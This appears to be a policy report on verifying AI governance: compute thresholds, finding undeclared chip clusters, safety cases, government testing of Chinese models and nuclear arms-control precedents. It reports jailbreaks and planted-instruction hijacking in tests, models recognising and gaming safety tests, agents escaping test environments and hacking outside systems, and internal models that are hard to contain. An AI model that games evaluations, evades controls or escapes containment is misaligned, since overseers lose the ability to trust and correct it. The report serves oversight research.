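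Another objection is that a government could use the registry to suppress models it dislikes. China's companion rules, for example, forbid content that violates "socialist core values" as well as content that encourages suicide. McKernon and colleagues answer that a registry should record information without setting standards or issuing licences. But if businesses must refuse unlisted models, an official who can delay or deny a listing can keep a model off much of the market, whether or not the law calls this a licence.

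Officials would have less of this power if they had to list every developer who submitted a complete entry. But the FCC's database shows how easily dishonest providers can get onto a list that accepts filings without examining them. A government could list developers automatically, check a sample of entries afterwards, and, after a quick hearing, remove developers whose entries were false. A developer that invented its test results could still reach customers until someone checked its entry.

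## Compute reporting and the search for undeclared compute

A developer who leaves a large model out of a registry still needs thousands of chips to train it. Other companies make and sell those chips, and often house and power them too, so a verifier may be able to find a developer who reports nothing by looking at what its suppliers report. The chance of finding one depends mostly on the size of its cluster (a group of chips that work together), because 100,000 chips are hard to hide but 1,000 look much like an ordinary business's equipment.

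### Who has to report

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The rules became enforceable in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

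California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

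Both state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers have duties. In New York, large developers must file a statement of their identity, contact details and, if privately held, their owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. An earlier text covered developers based on their compute spending. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that legislators agreed to replace this test with $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded start-up with a huge model and few sales could avoid the heavier duties.

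Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second to the US federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American, European and British policies all relied on developers' own figures. None of the three included an independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had left out a run.

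### How many chips a large run needs

Anyone who knows how many chips a developer has can work out which training runs are possible. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs:

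10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) = about 32,000 chips

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 chips. A developer that gets twice as much useful work from each chip needs half as many. A verifier who knows only the number of chips and days can therefore rule out some claims as impossible, but may be wrong about the size of a run by a factor of two.

### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The verifier must both check that declared uses of compute follow the rules and establish that there are no large undeclared uses, which could take place in a data centre the verifier already knows about or in a cluster that nobody has reported.

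A violator will probably choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of violations in declared clusters but only 30% in hidden ones. A violator that knows this will hide its cluster and face a 30% risk. Raising the detection rate in declared clusters to 99% would not change that risk. Most of the technical proposals nevertheless concern declared clusters.

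One such proposal is *hardware attestation*, in which a chip produces signed evidence of what it has run. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, along with a feature called secure boot, which stops the chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software records which model, code and data the chip used, and signs the record for the verifier to check. Another feature, confidential computing, could let the verifier test the model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private computing.

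Attestation does little about chips outside the scheme. The verifier receives no records from them and can't notice that records are missing unless it already knows the chips exist.

Manufacturers could close part of this gap by making chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence, so a hidden cluster would soon be useless. But the millions of chips already in use don't have this feature. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

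The lock would also have to withstand attacks by a government with physical access to the chip. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's computers, so some proposals require several parties to agree first.

Verifiers could instead attach power meters or devices that record network traffic to existing chips. These avoid some of the weaknesses of built-in security, but they are less precise, and a verifier can attach them only to chips it has found.

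### Chip production and sales records

A developer that refuses to report its chips still can't easily make its own. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than twenty factories to monitor. They estimate that governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations within a year if they wanted to.

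Sales records usually identify a chip's owner but not the building that houses it. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Most of their owners may be ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips. But a million chips as fast as the H100 could carry out about thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

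Even a good count of chips can miss enough of them for several large training runs. Suppose a verifier estimates a country's stock at five million chips, with an error of 3%, or 150,000 chips. That is enough for more than four runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about eighteen in a year. The verifier would need an error below 0.64% to notice from the total alone that 32,000 chips, roughly enough for one such run, were missing.

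A registry that lists each chip separately makes the problem much easier. Suppose owners have registered all five million chips, and one owner secretly moves 32,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who physically checks 500 random entries has a 96% chance of finding at least one chip missing. But some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as repairs or clerical mistakes. If 1% are, the inspector should expect about five innocent gaps in a sample of 500, and would need a few thousand checks to notice the additional 0.64% that were secretly moved.

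Sampling can't reveal a chip that never entered the registry, such as one sold years before the registry began. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden compute only once, when an agreement started. Governments would still have to prevent theft and smuggling afterwards. The largest drawback of the search may be political, since inspectors would need access to private and perhaps military buildings.

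### Cloud customer checks

Some developers rent chips instead of buying them. Cloud providers already keep records, for billing and maintenance, of the number and type of chips a customer uses, how they are arranged and how long they are used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, conclude that these records are probably enough to estimate how much compute a customer has used and to recognise a large training run. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't tell what the training data contained or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

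Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Software this accurate could still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs, and that the software correctly classifies 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so 72% of its flags would be wrong. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested how the software performs when customers disguise their work.

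Records are more useful if the provider knows who the customer is. The 2023 order began a plan to require American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to the domestic customers using the most compute. Banks carry out similar checks. The cost should be modest because providers already collect most of the data. Customers would lose some privacy, and providers might lose business to countries with looser rules.

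Customer checks can identify a developer that has joined no scheme, if its cloud company takes part. They don't cover a developer that runs its own data centre unless the law treats the developer as its own cloud provider, which Heim and colleagues recommend. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. Governments would therefore need providers to share some information and other countries to adopt similar rules.

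### Satellite images, cooling and electricity

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs equipment outside the building to remove it. Epoch AI, a research group, searches satellite images for this cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It compares the images with building permits, news reports and company statements. In September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. By 3 December its estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

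The remaining 54% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its researchers also find some buildings hard to assess, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Satellite images are better for finding a site than for estimating how many chips it holds. To estimate a site's power, the researchers measure its cooling equipment. At one building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of computing power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that converts other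 chips into the number of H100s with the same performance. If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true power could be anywhere from 169 to 332 MW. The upper end would leave room for about 80,000 more H100-equivalents, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Satellite images are also cheap, and some are free. A non-profit can analyse them without permission from the country photographed. But the method works less well for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, but the result is plausible because smaller data centres have less cooling equipment to see from above.

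The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of cooling equipment and their rough figure of 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents. The times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large cooling units | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 29 days | 10 months |
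| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 years | 79 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would take eight years to finish a training run at California's compute threshold, so a verifier using that threshold can mostly ignore clusters of this size. The same cluster could finish a run at the European threshold in ten months, and satellite images would probably not reveal the cluster.

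Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. In 2023 the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. It had an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses use that much power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training. The method also needs electricity companies to cooperate, and a government outside the agreement could forbid them to.

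These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Training a leading model has so far taken many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A violator would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the true chances are probably lower. They may fall further as AI systems take over more of the work.

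Whistleblower programmes and interviews cost little and need no new technology. They can reveal a hidden cluster, a false declaration or an attempt to tamper with a chip. But they work best when employees can regularly meet the verifier in person, and a state that has refused to join is unlikely to allow this. Its people could still contact a foreign government, though at much greater risk.

National intelligence agencies can investigate another state without its consent by recruiting sources, intercepting communications and breaking into computer systems. Nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from these agencies. However, their error rates are secret, and the agencies may be unable to show other countries the evidence without exposing a source.

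Combining search methods helps, but the methods tend to miss the same small sites. Suppose satellites would miss a site 40% of the time and informants would miss it 50% of the time. If the two were independent, both would miss it 20% of the time. The actual figure would be higher, because a smaller site needs a smaller building, less electricity and fewer staff, which makes it harder for every method to find.

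### Better algorithms and smaller sites

The amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take about 3,600 two years from now. Training it would require only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the thresholds in California and New York. To keep covering equally capable models, governments would have to lower their thresholds, but France and Germany have been pressing for a higher one.

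Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. Combined with better algorithms, this would cut the power needed for the same result to about a fifth each year. A run that needs 32 MW today would need about 7 MW next year on the latest chips, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. A developer with a hidden stock of older chips would benefit only from the better algorithms.

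Developers can also train one model at several sites, as Google did with Gemini. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 chips split among twenty data centres. They think a state determined to break an agreement could afford this even if it cost 30% more. Verifiers would have to look for much smaller buildings. Chip records would remain useful, because splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. The extra sites might also give whistleblowers more opportunities.

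Better algorithms help the largest developers too, so those with the most compute will probably continue to have the most capable models. Baker and colleagues therefore think verification can still be useful at the frontier, even though nobody can indefinitely prevent smaller developers from catching up. Governments could learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before smaller developers' models can do the same.

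### What is feasible, and how soon

Scher and Thiergart agree with Baker and colleagues that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start long before secure hardware is ready, and that following chips from the factory is more reliable than looking for hidden buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider the search for secret data centres "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime". Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

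Researchers differ on what governments could do at short notice. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had the political will. Inspectors with enough access could count chips, install cameras and read code while engineers developed less intrusive methods. Baker and colleagues put more emphasis on methods that protect companies' secrets, and they expect that states could circumvent the technical ones until research has made substantial progress.

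They also disagree about identifying a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use. Baker and colleagues consider this too imprecise to complete any part of verification by itself. Scher and Thiergart think it could work within two years if inspectors briefly saw the code and recorded what permitted work looked like. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. Both ideas apply only to chips the verifier has already located.

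Baker and colleagues are more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart about verification in the longer term. They described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement and found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, though engineers have not yet built or tested many of the technologies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that methods designed today would work against a state that has help from far more capable AI.

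In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding secure processors to existing chips would take one to three years and that producing better-protected new chips would take two to five. Ansari's April 2026 review still lists on-chip measurement of compute as a research problem and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips have it. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading design and an expected $2–10 million for related work in 2025. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the cost of Google's Omaha site alone at $9 billion.

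## Safety cases and testing a developer that does not cooperate

Chip records can show that a developer was able to train a powerful model, but a verifier needs evidence about the model itself to judge whether it is dangerous. A cooperative developer can present that evidence in a safety case. If the developer refuses, outside testers can examine only what it has released, and they learn much more from a test the model fails than from one it passes.

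### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and stated limits. Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer claims that people with no hacking experience won't be able to use the model to break into a hospital's network. It argues that the model refuses nearly all requests for help with an attack, and that a monitoring system catches most attackers who get past the refusals. Its evidence is the monitor's logs and the results from people who tried to misuse the model. The stated limits are that the case covers one version of the model, running on the developer's own servers, for six months.

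A reviewer could accept all the evidence and still reject the argument. Suppose refusals stop 99% of 10,000 attempted attacks and the monitor catches 90% of the rest. Then 100 attempts get past the refusals and 10 get past both safeguards. But if the developer measured the 90% on ordinary attacks, it may not apply to these 100. An attack disguised as a routine security check might fool both the model and the monitor, so as many as 100 attempts could succeed. The developer would need to test the monitor on attacks that the model failed to refuse.

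If the developer later publishes the model's weights, users can run it without the monitor and retrain it not to refuse. The old test results, though still accurate, would no longer support the safety claim.

### Evidence that only the developer holds

Outside testers can check some of this evidence without the developer's help, depending on their access.

| Evidence | With published weights | With paid access only | With no access |
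|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Yes, even with its refusals removed | Partly, because filters may hide some abilities | Only from the developer's claims |
| Whether safeguards work | The model's own refusals, but not the developer's filters | Yes, as customers experience them | No |
| Training records | No | No | No |
| Use inside the company | No | No | No |
| Security against theft | No | No | Only if a break-in becomes public |
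| Unreleased versions | No | No | No |

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that published weights give testers the most freedom by letting them work outside the developer's service. The developer can't watch those tests or change the model partway through, whereas with paid access it can do both and can also close a tester's account.

A tester who buys access to a model sees less than one working with the developer. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared a Chinese model with three American ones, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To measure what the American models could do, CAISI used versions that ordinary customers can't buy, with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off.

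Testers with no access must rely largely on what the developer publishes, which can be misleading. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model made it look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, included some that weren't public, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

### American tests of Chinese models

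CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is CAISI's new name, describes two tasks. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their models. It also assesses the systems of "adversary" countries, and it needs no agreement to do so if the weights are public.

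Its published assessments of Chinese models began with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. For UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports its estimate for GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai. (Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai.)

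| Model | Published | Selected result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past refusals), compared with 8% for American models | NIST |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Solved 40% of the Cybench hacking tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 | CAISI |
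| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Scored 21% at turning known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Scored 32% on the same browser test | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | About four months behind leading American systems | AsiaOne |

The developers don't appear to have taken part. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. Apart from its own tests, it used only results that Z.ai had already published. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) describes similar tests on downloaded copies of the earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI's accounts of the Kimi tests mention no help from Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI.

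A tester working alone could set up a model badly and underestimate its abilities. CAISI guarded against this by using the settings that Z.ai recommended and reproducing two of the company's own results. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had published for them. If a developer published no such instructions, outside testers might not realise how much ability they had missed.

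To compare models that took different tests, CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The gap between the two scores determines the model's chance of solving the task, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are better by a factor of:

10^(460/400) = about 14

On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds on the same task are about 0.28 to 1, a success rate of 22%. The method summarises many tests in one number, but the number's reliability depends on which tests are selected. Kimi K3's score is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks because the way the model was hosted limited what the two institutes could run.

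Other testers can check CAISI's findings when the weights are public, as they did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular, an AI security company, then found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and never refused an offensive task. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64–100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Irregular's results support theirs. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that its own evaluation found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超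 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Why a failed test shows more than a passed one

The British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded once, which shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network on its own if someone first gives it a way in.

If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, the institutes had a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no success in ten attempts. They might then have concluded that the model couldn't do it. More attempts reduce this risk but don't remove it. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it work, while criminals who try it 100,000 times can expect about 100 successes.

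Passing one kind of test may also be a poor predictor of passing another. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an obviously malicious purpose. CAISI also left the model's own refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

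A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Good behaviour there is weak evidence of how the model would act if it thought the situation was real.

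Failed tests need some interpretation too. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so its success doesn't show that it could break into a well-run bank. Tests can also overstate ability. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so it got correct answers without doing the work the test was meant to measure.

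Most of these results also came too late to affect the release. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after people could first download the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. That left time for a warning, but neither institute had the power to stop the release.

### Models that never leave the company

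None of these methods works on a model that a developer keeps to itself. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be safely released, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

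Outside testers can't download the companies' internal models or pay to use them. They can learn little about these models by testing the public ones, which lack some of the internal models' abilities.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but the model could still escape its controls, and someone could steal it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A safety case for internal use would need its own claim, for example that the model can't copy its weights to an outside computer. The evidence would come from the company's security systems and logs, which only the company can open to a reviewer.

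### Scorecards of developers

Several groups score developers on their safety practices, whether or not the developers want a score. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. A framework sets out how a company will identify dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do about them. The paper used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the companies scored between 8% and 35%. The scores measure only the written plans, so a company that ignores its plan could still score well, and a careful company that published no plan would get no score.

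The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, covers more kinds of evidence in its AI Safety Index. Experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harms from current models. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. Some indicators use safety test results, so the index partly measures how models behave. But it also relies on published documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that discloses little will usually do worse.

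Other scorecards are designed to measure disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, records what DeepSeek has published about its training data. DeepSeek states that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It adds that some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them intentionally. This is more than many developers disclose, but readers can't check it without the training records.

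Wang and colleagues' scores for the 2023–24 White House commitments also measure disclosure. A low score on any of these scorecards is therefore a reason to ask a developer who stays out for more information, but it is poor evidence that the developer's models are more dangerous than a competitor's.

### Incidents, employees and legal demands

*Incident reports* can reveal things that a developer would rather not test or publish. Hugging Face discovered the OpenAI agent in its systems because it was the victim, and it defended itself with GLM-5.2, according to Baptista and Chen. But the number of known incidents depends heavily on who looks for and reports them. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had recently revealed that AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked into outside systems. Reuters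 found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but no evidence that any of the agents had escaped its operators' control, AsiaOne reports. Chinese developers may have had fewer escapes or disclosed fewer, so a simple count of incidents would penalise the companies that report them.

Employees are among the few sources on models a company hasn't released, and Axios's November report depended on them. Their accounts can be one-sided, and readers usually can't check them. Companies can also discourage employees from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't protect an engineer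 in Beijing.

In a lawsuit, a court can make a developer hand over internal documents. In a copyright case that authors brought against Meta, messages made public in early 2025 showed staff discussing the use of a pirate library to train models. Outside testers could hardly have proved this from the models alone. But such evidence comes out only if somebody sues, often years after the event, and covers only what is relevant to the dispute. Courts also keep many of the documents secret.

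Regulators can act without a lawsuit. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself, and it can fine a developer who refuses. This power works best on companies with staff or sales in Europe. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, but it still didn't have the information it had requested.

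### Objections to tests nobody asked for

Critics of CAISI's tests accuse it of serving American interests. Hartford, who develops open-weight models, calls the 2025 report "a political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and objects that it found no backdoors or spyware. The accusation has some basis. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and the report measured both the models' security and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. NIST also tasks the centre with ensuring American dominance of international standards.

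However, a model can be dangerous without a deliberate backdoor. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly available attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2.

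A developer can rerun the public tests and dispute the scores, but CAISI keeps some of its tests private. Publishing them would let developers train their models on the questions. Institutes in other countries could make the results more credible by repeating the work with their own private tests, as Japan's institute did with GLM-5.3.

Developers could also object that these tests don't match the product they sell. CAISI ran the Chinese models without any added filters, but left the American companies' filters on when it tested safeguards. It acknowledges that results from Z.ai's own service might differ. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the weights, which come without filters, but not for judging Z.ai's online service.

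Companies that sell access to closed models have a further reason to object, because a tester trying to get past their safeguards looks much like a criminal. A published method could also help real attackers, though testers can reduce that risk by telling the company first and leaving out details until it has fixed the problem. Terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. A company could make that promise without joining any verification scheme, and it could still ban customers who were plainly trying to cause harm.

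## Arms control with states that never joined

For more than fifty years, governments have run arms control treaties that a few states refuse to join. They have limited trade with these states, struck individual deals with them and monitored them from abroad for weapons tests. Governments have learned a lot about these states this way, but it is harder to show that these measures persuaded any of them to join.

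### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, do not have to give them up immediately but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Articles II and III of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* set out these duties.

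India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's 1967 cut-off makes joining unusually hard for them, because they could join only as states without nuclear weapons and would have to give up their arsenals first.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons put all their nuclear material under safeguards. According to the IAEA (2025), India, Israel and Pakistan have *item-specific* safeguards, which cover only particular facilities and materials. Suppose a country has ten reactors, two of them bought abroad on condition that inspectors could visit. The inspectors can establish that the fuel in those two stayed in peaceful use, but the country can use the other eight to make plutonium for bombs without breaking any agreement.

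Other governments may not learn much from these inspections either. Under safeguards rules collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the IAEA can publish a summary list of the items it safeguards only if its governing board decides to. Publishing anything more also requires the consent of every state directly concerned.

### The suppliers' rule and India's exemption

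In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. According to the IAEA, the major exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response, because the explosion had shown that buyers could misuse peaceful technology. The group is also voluntary, and had 48 participating governments according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

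At first, suppliers generally asked for safeguards only on what they sold, so a state outside the NPT could buy a safeguarded reactor for electricity and keep an unsafeguarded one for weapons. At a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that, for any significant new nuclear export, a buyer that the NPT does not count as a nuclear-weapon state would need safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992).

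NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes two exceptions to the rule. Contracts from before 3 April 1992 were exempt, and suppliers could still send items that an existing safeguarded facility needed to operate safely. Russia used the safety exception to send India reactor fuel in 2001, although most of the group objected. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan and said an older agreement covered them. The group could not stop either sale, so a buyer needed only one supplier willing to interpret the exceptions broadly.

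India did not join the NPT in response. It built its own reactors, but by 2008 many were running well below capacity because the country lacked uranium. That September, after the United States campaigned for the change, the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 condition. India had agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to put 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors under safeguards, eight more than before. It also promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and to accept a version of the Additional Protocol, a further agreement on inspections.

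Critics complained that India had obtained the main commercial benefit of membership while keeping its weapons, and feared that the deal would help it make more of them. If a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 350, it has 50 tonnes left for weapons. If it can import fuel for the power stations, all 400 tonnes become available for weapons, even though inspectors account for every gram of the imports. The country would still need enough military reactors and processing plants to use the extra uranium, so the number of weapons would not necessarily rise eightfold.

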